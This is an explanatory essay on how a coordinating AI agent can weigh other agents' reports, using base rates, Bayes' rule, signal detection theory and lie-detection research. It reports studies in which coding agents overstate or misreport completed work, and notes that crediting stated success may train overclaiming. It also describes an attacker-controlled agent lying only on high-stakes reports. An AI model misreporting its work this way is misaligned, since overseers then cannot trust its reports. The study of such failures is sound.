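# How Much One AI Agent Should Believe Another's Reports

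## What it means for one AI agent to believe another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions as well as words. It runs commands, edits files, searches the web, and uses the results to choose its next step. Developers increasingly put several agents on one job, and each agent then relies on the others' messages for much of its information, such as whether a test passed, a source supports a claim, or a payment cleared. Some of those messages are false, so a receiving agent, or the person who builds it, needs a way to decide how much to believe each one.

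*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) traces the question of whether to believe other people to John Locke and Thomas Reid. Locke thought that other people's opinions add nothing to what one knows, even when they happen to be true. Reid answered in 1764 that people are entitled to believe what others tell them. Research on AI agents has begun to borrow from that debate and from psychologists' experiments on lying.

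### How agents report to one another

In an agent team, several agents divide up a goal, take tasks from a shared list and message each other, usually with one agent in charge (Rijo, 2026, *Agent team*). Sixteen agents running on Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler this way.

Anthropic's manual *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a system in which a lead agent starts other agents, assigns them tasks and combines the results. Each teammate has its own context window (the text a language model can take into account at once), and the lead's conversation does not carry over into it. The agents exchange messages through mailboxes, and each teammate sends the lead its final answer when it finishes. A simpler arrangement uses sub-agents, which each do one piece of work and return a result. In both arrangements, the coordinator has only a text report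 of the work until it opens the files or reruns a command, which takes time and computation. Agents also depend on shared notes over time. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent resuming a long job in a fresh context depends on the records of earlier sessions.

Suppose a coordinating agent asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the coding agent replies that "the fix passes all tests". This reply is a report, which is a claim of fact that one agent passes to another. The coding agent is the reporter and the coordinator is the receiver. Suppose also that 90% of reports of this kind are true. This percentage is the base rate, the coordinator's starting point before it knows anything about this particular report.

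The 90% in the example is a round number, but a plausible one. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from real coding sessions with logs of what the agents had done, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log supported. The reports held nearly six checkable claims on average, so the rate per claim is lower, about one in five judging by their published detection scores. The rate of false claims is lower still, because some unsupported claims will have been true by luck.

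### Honesty, competence and transmission

The coordinator can rely on the report "the fix passes all tests" only if three conditions hold. The coding agent must be honest (it reports what it believes) and competent (it has the facts right), and transmission must be faithful (its words reach the coordinator unaltered). Sperber and colleagues name the first two conditions for human informants, who must have genuine information and intend to share it. Transmission deserves separate treatment for AI agents because so many of their messages pass through other agents' summaries.

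*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines lying in the standard way, as stating what one believes to be false with the intention that the receiver accept it as true. The test compares a model's statement with its belief to measure honesty, and its belief with the facts to measure accuracy. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a false report is not necessarily a lie.

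Two cases from Yang and colleagues show how this happens. In one, a coding agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests, saw them all pass, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded to the wrong repository, and the proposed change that the user wanted updated had not moved. In the other, an agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check that described the previous version. The tests and the healthy service were real. Neither case needs an intention to deceive to explain it. Among 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, sometimes alongside genuine edits and passing checks. (Those are the claims that users caught, so the mix among unnoticed ones may differ.)

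A report can be wrong simply because the agent changed its work after last running it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes a model that vouched for its final program although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. On these small numbers, an agent seems to deserve more belief when it admits failure than when it claims success.

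Cruder behavior looks less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen set-ups of coding agents on small jobs with a tempting shortcut. In twelve runs, most set-ups never once took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. But an agent that did this one time in twenty would probably not do it at all in twelve runs. Logs also don't show whether an agent meant to mislead, and training may blur the line between a mistake and a lie. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits stated success rewards the report rather than the work, which could teach a model to overclaim even if nobody wanted it to.

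Transmission can fail even when the reporter is honest and right. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed briefs of twelve facts down chains of six agents, each of which saw only the previous message and restated it. At least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format with a strong model, compared with about 61% to 82% with a small model, depending on the format. Zeng also changed the name of the person responsible for a task partway along the small model's chains, and the wrong name reached the end in 83–100% of those chains. No agent could have corrected the name from the message, because nothing else in the brief implied the right one.

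Those agents had instructions to copy faithfully, but summarizing is riskier. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tracked restrictions that one agent had to pass to the next. An auditing model estimated the loss of restrictions at 28.3% when a summary left an approval for the next agent to resolve, and at zero when the next agent received the restriction directly.

### Belief, reliance and obedience

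Believing a report here means assigning it a probability of being true. The coordinator that knows only the base rate should give "the fix passes all tests" a probability of 90%. This definition doesn't depend on whether a language model has beliefs the way a person does, which is disputed. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, take the view that an AI system's outputs can be justified even if the system doesn't understand truth, as long as it reliably tracks it. A receiver's probabilities can be judged the same way, by whether the reports it rates at 90% turn out to be true about nine times in ten.

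Reliance is acting on the report, for instance by merging the fix into the main code. It depends on both the belief and the stakes. A 90% chance that the report is true may be enough to move on to the next bug but far too low to ship the fix to a hospital. Reliance can also occur without belief. In Anthropic's agent teams, when a teammate completes a task, the software automatically releases the tasks that were waiting for it, and no agent has to estimate whether the work is really finished.

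Obedience is following an instruction in a message. Sperber and colleagues observe that someone who asserts something claims enough authority on the facts to expect belief, whereas someone who requests something claims practical or moral authority to expect compliance. One message can contain both an assertion and a request. If the coding agent writes "the fix passes all tests, so delete the old branch", the coordinator may be certain that the fix passes and still have no reason to delete the branch.

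Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes software that distinguishes between believing a message and obeying it. In its sample message, one agent tells another "Schema migration finished" and adds that a further step is now safe. The receiving agent may believe this, but the message cannot approve a permission request, and the agent is instructed never to change its configuration because another session asked. A message such as "the user has approved this" is awkward because it is worded as a report but has the effect of an order. In its automatic permission mode, Anthropic's system treats such a relayed approval as untrusted input.

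Experiments also show that a model's willingness to believe a user can differ from its willingness to obey. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation*, had simulated users pressure seven language models, first to change their answers to questions and then, when the models acted as customer-support agents, to alter accounts without the required verification. Five of the seven never broke the verification rule, though some of those five had readily abandoned correct answers.

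### Changing a belief when evidence comes in

The coordinator often learns something beyond the report itself. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that this should make, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 90% is 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. DanielLC, AstraSequi and Ruby, in a short guide to odds, state the rule in a form equivalent to this:

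odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the report is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the report is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose the coordinator notices that the test run took four seconds, when the full set of tests usually takes several minutes. There are innocent explanations, such as results saved from an earlier run, but suppose such short runs are three times as likely when the report is false. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, and 9 × 1/3 = 3, so the odds that the report is true drop from 9:1 to 3:1. That is a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

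Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such reports, 900 are true and 100 are false. If 10% of the true reports and 30% of the false ones come from short runs, the coordinator will see 90 true reports and 30 false ones from short runs, so 75% of the reports from short runs are true. A short run is evidence that a report is false, but the report is still probably true because true reports were much more common to begin with.

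Evidence that sounds strong can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents add features to a program in stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages then passed the benchmark's hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A passing self-test therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 as evidence that the feature works. So it matters whether the coordinator is assessing the claim that a fix passes all tests or the claim that the bug is gone. If the coding agent wrote the tests, the first claim can be true and still be almost no evidence for the second.

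### Two errors, and what each one costs

A receiver can go wrong by believing a false report or by doubting a true one. The costs are rarely equal. Say that merging a broken fix costs five hours of repairs, while doubting a sound fix costs one hour of needless rework. At 90%, relying on the report has an expected cost of 0.1 × 5, or half an hour, and doubting it costs 0.9 × 1, or 54 minutes. The coordinator should rely on it. At 75% the figures are an hour and a quarter for relying and 45 minutes for doubting, and the coordinator should not. It still thinks the report is probably true. With these costs, though, relying makes sense only when the odds are better than 5 to 1. (The coordinator could also run the tests itself, which has a price of its own.)

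Over 1,000 reports, a coordinator that believes everything makes 100 errors by believing false reports, and loses 500 hours as a result. A coordinator that doubts every report accompanied by a short test run believes 70 false reports and doubts 90 true ones. It makes 160 errors but loses only 440 hours. Ranking the two by accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, would put the first coordinator ahead even though it loses more time.

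It would also have mixed up discrimination, which is how well a receiver tells true reports from false ones, with leaning, which is how readily it believes reports in general. The coordinator that watches for short runs accepts 90% of true reports and 70% of false ones, and the gap between those rates reflects its discrimination. A coordinator that rejected half of all reports at random would accept 50% of each, so it would believe fewer falsehoods despite having no discrimination. People trying to spot lies also have little discrimination. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that they average 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%.

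Basta and colleagues separate the traits by challenging each model both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. A test that only counts how often a model gives in to a mistaken user cannot distinguish a discerning model from a stubborn one. Similarly, if a fix that makes an agent "more skeptical" leads it to believe fewer true reports as well as fewer false ones, the agent may have become less trusting overall without getting better at telling them apart.

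### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber and colleagues call the mental mechanisms by which people guard against misinformation from others epistemic vigilance. People assess the source by considering whether the speaker is competent on this topic and well disposed towards this listener in these circumstances. They assess the content mainly by considering whether it fits with what they already believe. A coordinator checks the source when it looks up how the coding agent's earlier claims turned out, and checks the content when it compares the current claim with the length of the test run.

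On their account, understanding a message involves tentative trust. The listener works out what would follow if the message were true, and this may contradict something else the listener believes. The listener then has to give up either the message or that belief. A vigilant coordinator that had wrongly recorded the tests as failing should be open to correction by the coding agent.

Vigilance is therefore the opposite of blind trust, and is compatible with trusting most of the time. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians do not expect strangers to barge into them, and they walk close together without hesitation, but they casually watch where others are going. This usually takes so little effort that they do not notice doing it, but they pay closer attention when somebody starts to weave.

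## Where belief should start: lessons from human lie detection

Vigilance works well when listeners can compare a message with something they already know, but badly when they have only the speaker's words and manner to go on. Psychologists have tested the second case for decades by asking people to judge whether strangers are lying. The results suggest that a receiver without better evidence should start from the base rate and stay close to it.

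### How well people spot lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. In a typical study, about 40 people judged 16 messages, each from a different speaker and less than a minute long. The judges had no polygraph, no special training and no prior acquaintance with the speakers. On average, they were right 54% of the time, recognizing 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

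The result hardly varies. Half of the groups scored between 50% and 58%, and sampling error accounts for nearly half of the variation between studies. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) reports that people who judge credibility for a living do no better, and cites a 2008 analysis by Bond and DePaulo showing that individuals barely differ in this ability. So the average doesn't seem to hide a group of unusually good lie detectors.

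People's readiness to believe varies more than their accuracy. In studies where people caught more of the lies, they also wrongly rejected more of the truths, and Bond and DePaulo conclude that the groups differed mainly in how suspicious they were. On average, people judged about 57% of messages truthful, although in most of the studies only half were. This tendency to judge more than half of messages honest, whatever their actual honesty, is called truth-bias.

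Bond and DePaulo used a statistic called d′ (d-prime) to measure how well judges tell truths from lies, separately from any leaning toward one answer. If every message were scored for how honest it seems, d′ would be the gap between the average score of the truths and the average score of the lies, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). They found a gap of 0.24, so the two sets of scores overlap heavily, and even a judge with no leaning would be right only about 55% of the time.

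### Why accuracy is so low

People may be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few good signs to look for. The first explanation was popular for a long time because people's stated beliefs about liars are so inaccurate. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the belief people mentioned most often was that liars avoid eye contact, but gaze doesn't show whether someone is lying. If mistaken beliefs were the problem, teaching people the right signs would solve it.

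The signs themselves are weak, however. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues and found that many behaviors had little or no discernible link to lying. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense than truth-tellers, and they told less compelling stories. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, which uses simulations of deception research, argues that small studies and a preference for publishing striking results may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

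Hartwig and Bond put the two explanations in competition. They measured accuracy as the correlation between actual lying and judged lying, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and split it into three factors:

accuracy = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93 = 0.21

The first factor is how well a combination of observable cues predicts whether someone is lying. The second is how well such cues predict what judges will decide. The third is how closely the two sets of predictions agree, which would be low if people relied on the wrong cues. Raising this agreement from 0.93 to 1 would increase accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. Making judges perfectly consistent as well would increase accuracy to 0.36, the most these cues allow. In other kinds of judgment, the available cues predict the truth with an average correlation of 0.80.

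Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 from the other numbers, assuming that the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated. If those errors are related as they are in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Relying on the wrong cues would then matter more, but the weakness of the cues would still limit accuracy the most.

People's accounts of how they judge honesty are also misleading. Whether judges called someone a liar was only slightly related to eye contact but strongly related to an impression of incompetence, so an honest speaker who fumbles is at a disadvantage.

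### The exception claimed for detail

Detail is one of the few cues with some promise, and Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, tried having people ignore everything else. In two of their nine studies, people read students' written accounts of what they had just been doing on campus. Half of the students had in fact been staging the theft of an exam. Judgments of truthfulness, made on any basis the readers liked, classified 50–52% of the accounts correctly. Ratings of how detailed the accounts were classified 65–67% correctly. (These figures come from averaging many readers' ratings of each account, which smooths out individual error.)

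In another of the studies, four interviewers questioned 44 people and applied a fixed rule on the spot, believing any statement that scored at least six out of ten for detail. They correctly judged 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, or 79% overall. Across the nine studies, the reported accuracy of judging by detail ranged from 59% to 79%.

*A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) repeated part of this work with 549 people. Those who followed an explicit rule about detail were right 67% of the time, almost the same as in the original study. But people who considered four cues, including detail, were right 64.2% of the time, up from 59% in the original. People who judged by detail without an explicit rule reached only 62.4%. These results reasonably support paying attention to detail, but the case for ignoring all other cues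 is much weaker.

The setting also favored the method. The liars had been told to lie, and the truth-tellers had a fresh memory of an event and good reason to describe it fully. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that liars with more at stake might add more detail to their stories.

### What a weak verdict does to a strong starting belief

Suppose the coordinating agent could judge "the fix passes all tests" as well as people judge strangers. It would call 61% of true reports true, but it would catch only 47% of false ones and call the other 53% true. A verdict of "true" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.61/0.53, or about 1.15. This raises the odds that the report is true from 9:1 to about 10.4:1, and the probability from 90% to 91%. A verdict of "lie" has a ratio of 0.39/0.47, or about 0.83, which lowers the odds to about 7.5:1 and the probability to 88%.

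If 900 of 1,000 reports were true, this judge would reject 398 of the 1,000. Of those 398, 351 would be true, so nearly nine in ten of its accusations would be wrong. Bond and DePaulo found that when half of the messages were lies, "lie" verdicts were right 56% of the time, slightly more often than "true" verdicts. The judge in the example is no worse than the people in those studies, but more of its accusations are wrong because far fewer of the reports are lies.

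As before, merging a broken fix wastes five hours and doubting a sound one wastes one. A coordinator that obeyed this judge would therefore lose 616 hours over the 1,000 reports, while one that believed every report would lose 500. A coordinator that properly combined the verdicts with the base rate would ignore them in practice, because even after a verdict of "lie", the odds that the report is true are 7.5:1, still above the 5:1 threshold for believing it.

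Better evidence would change this. If the coordinator could match the four interviewers who scored statements for detail, a verdict of "lie" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.09/0.67. The odds that the report is truthful would fall from 9:1 to about 1.2:1, a probability of 55%, and the coordinator should not merge. A high base rate doesn't justify ignoring good evidence, but it does mean that only good evidence should change a decision.

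### Why accuracy depends on the share of truths

People are more often right about truths than about lies, simply because they say "true" more often. The communication researcher Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, calls this the veracity effect and credits the idea to Hee Sun Park, who had it as a master's student at the University of Hawaii. It follows that a single accuracy figure means little without the mix of messages behind it. Park and Levine turned this into a model. If t is the share of messages that are true, then with Bond and DePaulo's figures

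accuracy = 0.61t + 0.47(1 − t)

This gives the familiar 54% at t = 0.5 and about 60% at t = 0.9, although the judge is no better at telling lies from truths. The table compares this judge with two policies that need no judgment.

| Share of reports that are true | Human-quality judge | Believe everything | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 57% | 70% | 30% |
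| 90% | 60% | 90% | 10% |

The judge beats both policies only when the share of truths lies between about 46% and 55%. Most research falls inside that band. In Bond and DePaulo's analysis, 343 of the 384 groups judged equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes their data to examine truth-bias, the veracity effect and the implications of the 50–50 design. An even split is a sensible way to measure how well people tell lies from truths, but it is a poor guide to how often they are right in daily life, or to what an agent should do with reports that are nearly all true.

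If 900 of 1,000 reports are true, believing all of them gives 90% accuracy but catches no lies. The human-quality judge catches 47 of the 100 false reports but also rejects 351 true ones. It is better than believing everything only when believing a false report does at least seven and a half times as much harm as doubting a true one, which is the case for some reports.

The model assumes that the 61% and the 47% stay the same as the share of truths changes. If people grew more suspicious when they noticed more lies around them, accuracy would not rise in a straight line with the share of truths. *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) reports three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 people, that varied this share. Accuracy rose in a straight line in all three. This held for people who took part in the conversation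 and those who only watched, for acquaintances and strangers, and regardless of whether the judges had earlier encountered truths or lies.

### Truth-default theory

Levine explains this steadiness with truth-default theory, which holds that people usually take a message as honest, without considering that it might be deceptive, until something triggers suspicion. A truth-default differs from truth-bias, which is a pattern in the judgments people make about honesty, because under a truth-default the listener makes no such judgment.

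Levine argues that presuming honesty is adaptive. Most communication is honest, so the presumption is usually correct, and it lets people communicate efficiently, though they are occasionally fooled. The weakness of the cues to deception strengthens the argument, because a listener who scrutinized every speaker would spend effort, catch about half of the lies and offend many honest people.

The uneven spread of lies also supports this argument. In surveys by Levine and colleagues, most people reported lying rarely, and a few prolific liars told most of the lies, so the average number of lies per day describes hardly anyone. The same could be true of a 90% base rate. If nine agents are each right 98% of the time, one is right only 18% of the time, and all ten make the same number of reports, then 90% of the reports are right. Believing reports by default would be safer than the 90% average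 implies with the first nine agents, but a serious mistake with the other one.

Levine also thinks that accuracy is slightly above chance because a few people are bad liars. Some people seem honest and others don't, but for most people this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. A rough calculation shows that a few bad liars could be enough. Suppose that one lie in eight is obvious to everyone, and that judges reject 39% of all other messages, whether true or false. They would then recognize 61% of truths and about 47% of lies, which is what Bond and DePaulo found. But a faint sign in every lie would produce the same averages, so these figures can't show which explanation is right.

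Outside the laboratory, people discover most lies afterwards, from a confession or from evidence that contradicts what someone said. They catch very few by watching the speaker closely. So a person who believes others by default still gets corrected, but only after a delay.

### Truth-bias as an informed guess

In *ALIED*, named for its "adaptive lie detector" account, Street (2015) disputes that belief is a default. Street distinguishes information about a particular statement, such as a confession or the amount of detail, from information about statements of its kind, such as how often salespeople lie. When information about the statement is poor, people rely on information about its kind. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so this usually produces a truth-bias, but police officers, who report expecting most people to lie to them, show a lie-bias. In Bayes' rule, information about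 the statement supplies the likelihood ratio and information about its kind supplies the base rate.

Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts*, used an invented trivia game to test how people combine behavioral cues with what they expect of a situation. The supposed players had all had a chance to cheat, and all denied it. The 80 participants first learned how often a denial was honest when it came with a certain behavior, such as a higher-pitched voice. Denials were honest 80% of the time with some behaviors, 20% with others, and 50% with one, which made it useless as a cue. The researchers then told some participants that the game was easy, so most players had no need to cheat, and told the others that it was hard and most had cheated. When the only cue was the useless one, participants who expected honesty accepted 67% of the denials and those who expected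 lying accepted 41%. What participants had been told about the game made less difference as the cues became more informative.

This shows that people can quickly be led to lean either way. It is weaker evidence that they switch from one source of information to the other, because Bayes' rule alone predicts that the story's effect on belief will shrink somewhat as the cue gets stronger. Suppose the two stories put the odds of honesty at 2:1 and 1:2. With a useless cue, the resulting beliefs are 67% and 33%, a gap of about 33 points. With a cue that favors honesty 4 to 1, they are 89% and 67%, and the gap shrinks to 22 points even though the story carries the same weight. With the strongest cues, participants sometimes ignored the story altogether, which Bayes' rule would not justify.

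### What would tell the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict that people mostly believe each other in everyday life, but their predictions differ when most speakers lie and the listener knows it. Street predicts that accuracy would then rise as lies become more common, reversing the slope of the Park-Levine line, whereas a fixed default to believe implies that accuracy would fall. Using the experiment's figures, if people who expect lies accept 41% of both truths and lies, their accuracy is 0.41t + 0.59(1 − t), which falls as t, the proportion of true statements, rises.

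If belief is the default, disbelief should take extra time or attention. Street cites experiments in which it didn't. People who had been made suspicious judged about as many statements to be lies when a second task distracted them as when they could concentrate. Street also reports that truth-bias shrinks when people may answer "unsure", as one would expect if the bias comes from guessing.

Neither test is decisive, because truth-default theory allows for triggers, and hearing that most players cheated could be one. Street objects that the theory's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that produces a verdict of "lie" can be counted as a trigger after the fact. Both sides also face the problem that asking "is this person lying?" makes a listener think about lying, so an experiment that asks for verdicts can't show how people respond when the question never occurs to them. A better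 experiment would have people act on messages with no mention of deception, vary how many of the earlier messages had turned out false, and ask participants afterward what they had suspected. A gradual decline in belief with experience would favor Street, while belief that held steady until some particular event would favor Levine.

The evidence is mixed. In the 2014 experiments, accuracy rose with the share of truths even among people who had already encountered lies. This fits Levine's account better, unless those people never recognized the lies. Street concedes that the adaptive account doesn't explain how people combine several kinds of general information, and that making people suspicious sometimes reduces their truth-bias without reversing it.

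The accounts suggest different designs for an agent. One receiver accepts every report unless an alarm goes off. The other starts from an estimate of the base rate for each kind of report. They behave identically while 90% of reports are true. If an update to the coding agent cuts the share of true reports to 40%, the first receiver keeps accepting them until something sets off the alarm, while the second lowers its starting belief as failures come in. The second design is better if somebody records the failures, but without that feedback its starting belief is just a fixed default.

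### What carries over to AI agents

None of these experiments used reports from AI agents, so the 54% can't be carried over as it stands. The reasoning about weak evidence and base rates can, because it depends only on the numbers. (How far language models themselves share the human leaning towards belief is a separate matter.)

An agent has no face or voice, but this matters less than one might expect. Bond and DePaulo found that people detected lies about as well from written transcripts as from sound, and worse from silent video. The larger difference is that human cues arise because liars are a little tenser and have no memory of the event to draw on. There is no reason to assume that an agent's prose changes in the same ways when its report is false. Human habits of judgment could even mislead a receiver, because people tend to disbelieve speakers who seem ambivalent, while the *AgentSWE*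 benchmark suggests that an agent that admits failure deserves extra belief.

Detail is probably the cue that transfers worst from humans to AI agents. A language model can produce file names, timings and test counts for work it never did, with almost no extra computation. Accurate details can also be irrelevant, as with the coding agent that tested its work and then uploaded it to the wrong repository. Details still help when the coordinator can check them, by opening the file or comparing the test count with the log. But then the evidence comes from the check, and more detail only gives the coordinator more to check.

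Many false reports from agents are honest mistakes, which a lie detector can't catch. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reports are false, and 20 of those are lies and 80 are mistakes. A perfect lie detector would remove the 20 lies and leave 980 reports, of which 900 are true. The coordinator's belief in a report that passed would rise from 90% to 92%. Evidence about competence, such as whether the agent ran the tests on the final version of the code, is relevant to all 100 false reports.

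The human pattern of a few prolific liars may also need adjusting for AI agents. Many agents can run on the same model and may share its weaknesses, so false reports could cluster by model, task or type of claim rather than by individual agent.

Agents leave records, which is the most hopeful difference between them and people. People usually learn of a lie after the damage, whereas a coordinator can often read the test log before it merges anything. The experiments on human lie detection deliberately withheld that kind of help, so their results don't limit how accurate a receiver with logs can be. Street describes an experiment by Bond and colleagues that suggests how to use such evidence. People who knew a speaker's motive, which in that setting determined whether the speaker was lying, were almost always right. When they could also observe the speaker's behavior, their accuracy fell to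 just under 80%, because they gave weight to this less reliable cue. A coordinator that has the log should likewise ignore how confident the report sounds.

Questions chosen to draw out diagnostic information improve people's accuracy at detecting lies. Levine describes a probing effect, in which merely hearing a speaker questioned makes people more inclined to believe the answer, but no more accurate at judging it. If the same holds for agents, "are you sure?" is a poor question, and it is better to ask for the exact command and its output.

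### Where the argument for default belief fails

Street is explicit that truth-bias, the tendency to believe by default, helps only where most people tell the truth. Suppose that a coding agent often claims to have found the cause of an intermittent bug, and that 30% of these claims are true. A coordinator that believed them all would be wrong 70% of the time. Even a verdict of "true" from a judge who detects lies as well as people do would raise the probability only from 30% to 33%. The coordinator should start by doubting such claims, even if it should give a 90% probability to the same agent's reports about passing tests.

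Sometimes nobody knows the base rate. A new agent might be right 95% of the time or only 65%. If the coordinator finds these equally likely, its starting belief should be 80%, the average of the two. Relying on the report would then lose an hour on average, and doubting it would lose 48 minutes. If the coordinator had used a familiar agent's 90% instead, it would have merged. The uncertainty also makes early checks more useful than later ones, because each result gives evidence of which sort of agent this is.

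The argument fails most completely when the reporter can choose when to lie. A base rate describes a run of reports, and it applies to the next one only if that report resembles the rest. An agent under an attacker's control could report honestly on 99 trivial fixes and lie about the hundredth, which opens a security hole, so that 99% of its reports would be true but the only one that mattered would be false. The attacker can also see when the receiver has stopped checking, so a policy of default belief can itself lower the base rate of truth among the reports with the highest stakes.

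## How readily language models believe what they are told

A base rate is the probability that a report is true, estimated before the coordinator reads it. But the coordinator is a language model, and it may accept or reject reports more readily than the base rate and the evidence justify. Its builder can measure this by giving it reports known to be true or false and counting how many of each kind it accepts.

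### Separating discrimination from leaning

Let H be the share of true reports that the receiver believes, and F the share of false reports that it believes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze yes-or-no judgments made under uncertainty, turns these two shares into separate measures of discrimination and leaning:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

leaning: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

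Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The formulas assume that the receiver believes a report if it seems true enough to exceed some threshold, and that the impressions made by true and by false reports form bell curves with the same spread. z(H) is how far the average true report lies above the threshold, and z(F) is how far the average false report does. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels out the threshold and leaves d′, the same gap between averages that Bond and DePaulo measured in people. c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. It is negative if the receiver leans towards belief and positive if the receiver leans towards doubt.

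Suppose the coordinator believes 95 of 100 true reports and 80 of 100 false ones. Then z(H) is 1.64 and z(F) is 0.84, so d′ is 0.80 and c is −1.24. This coordinator can somewhat tell true reports from false ones, but it still believes most of the false ones. People in the lie-detection experiments, who were right 54% of the time, leaned much less toward belief, with a c of about −0.18.

Leaning towards belief is not a mistake in itself. By Bayes' rule, the threshold should sit where the impression is just strong enough to justify relying on the report, which gives

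ideal c = ln(required odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the costs used so far, the coordinator needs odds of 5 to 1 before it merges a fix, and the base rate gives it 9 to 1. If its d′ is 0.9, its ideal leaning is ln(5/9)/0.9, or about −0.65. For the coding agent's claims to have found the cause of an intermittent bug, of which only 30% are true, the ideal is about +2.7. At that setting the coordinator would reject nearly all of them.

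### From early chatbots to reasoning models

In the first measurements, language models leaned strongly towards belief. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) had people and chatbots judge whether messages were honest. The chatbots, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged 67–99% of messages honest, depending on how the question was worded, while people judged 59–64% honest. GPT-4 also didn't suspect deception unless asked about it, as truth-default theory predicts for people.

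Those models are now outdated. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested eight later ones on 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake. Each model judged every review under three prompts, for 4,800 judgments in all. One prompt was a neutral question about whether the writer was lying or telling the truth, another included a warning that the text might be deceptive, and the third included the correct information that half of the texts were deceptive.

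With the neutral prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku recognized 92% of the truths and 33% of the lies. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers), recognized 75% of the truths and 59% of the lies. Haiku therefore believed 67% of the lies and o3 believed 41%. Although o3 caught nearly twice as many lies, the formulas give the two models similar discrimination, 0.97 for Haiku and 0.90 for o3. They differed mainly in leaning, which was −0.92 for Haiku and −0.22 for o3. The table gives the same calculation for four of the models.

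| Model | Prompt | Truths believed (H) | Lies believed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Neutral | 92% | 67% | 0.97 | −0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Warning | 74% | 57% | 0.47 | −0.41 |
| o3 | Neutral | 75% | 41% | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| o3 | Warning | 74% | 25% | 1.32 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neutral | 86% | 47% | 1.16 | −0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Warning | 39% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
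| DeepSeek R1 | Neutral | 95% | 90% | 0.36 | −1.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Warning | 80% | 58% | 0.64 | −0.52 |

Whether it is better to lean toward belief or doubt depends on the job. If the coordinator treated the coding agent's reports as Haiku treated hotel reviews, it would doubt 72 of 900 true reports and believe 67 of 100 false ones, losing 407 hours. If it behaved like o3, it would lose 430 hours. Haiku, the more credulous model, does slightly better here because most of the reports are true.

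After the warning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from tending to believe reviews to tending to doubt them. On the same assumptions, the coordinator would lose 361 hours with Sonnet's neutral-prompt behavior and 649 with its behavior after the warning, which is worse than the 500 it would lose by believing everything. About 180 of the extra 288 hours come from doubting too readily when most reports are true, and the rest come from being worse at telling true reports from false ones. Some of that decline in accuracy may be chance, since there were only 100 reviews of each kind. A builder who adds "this report may be deceptive" to a prompt as a seemingly harmless precaution could get the same result.

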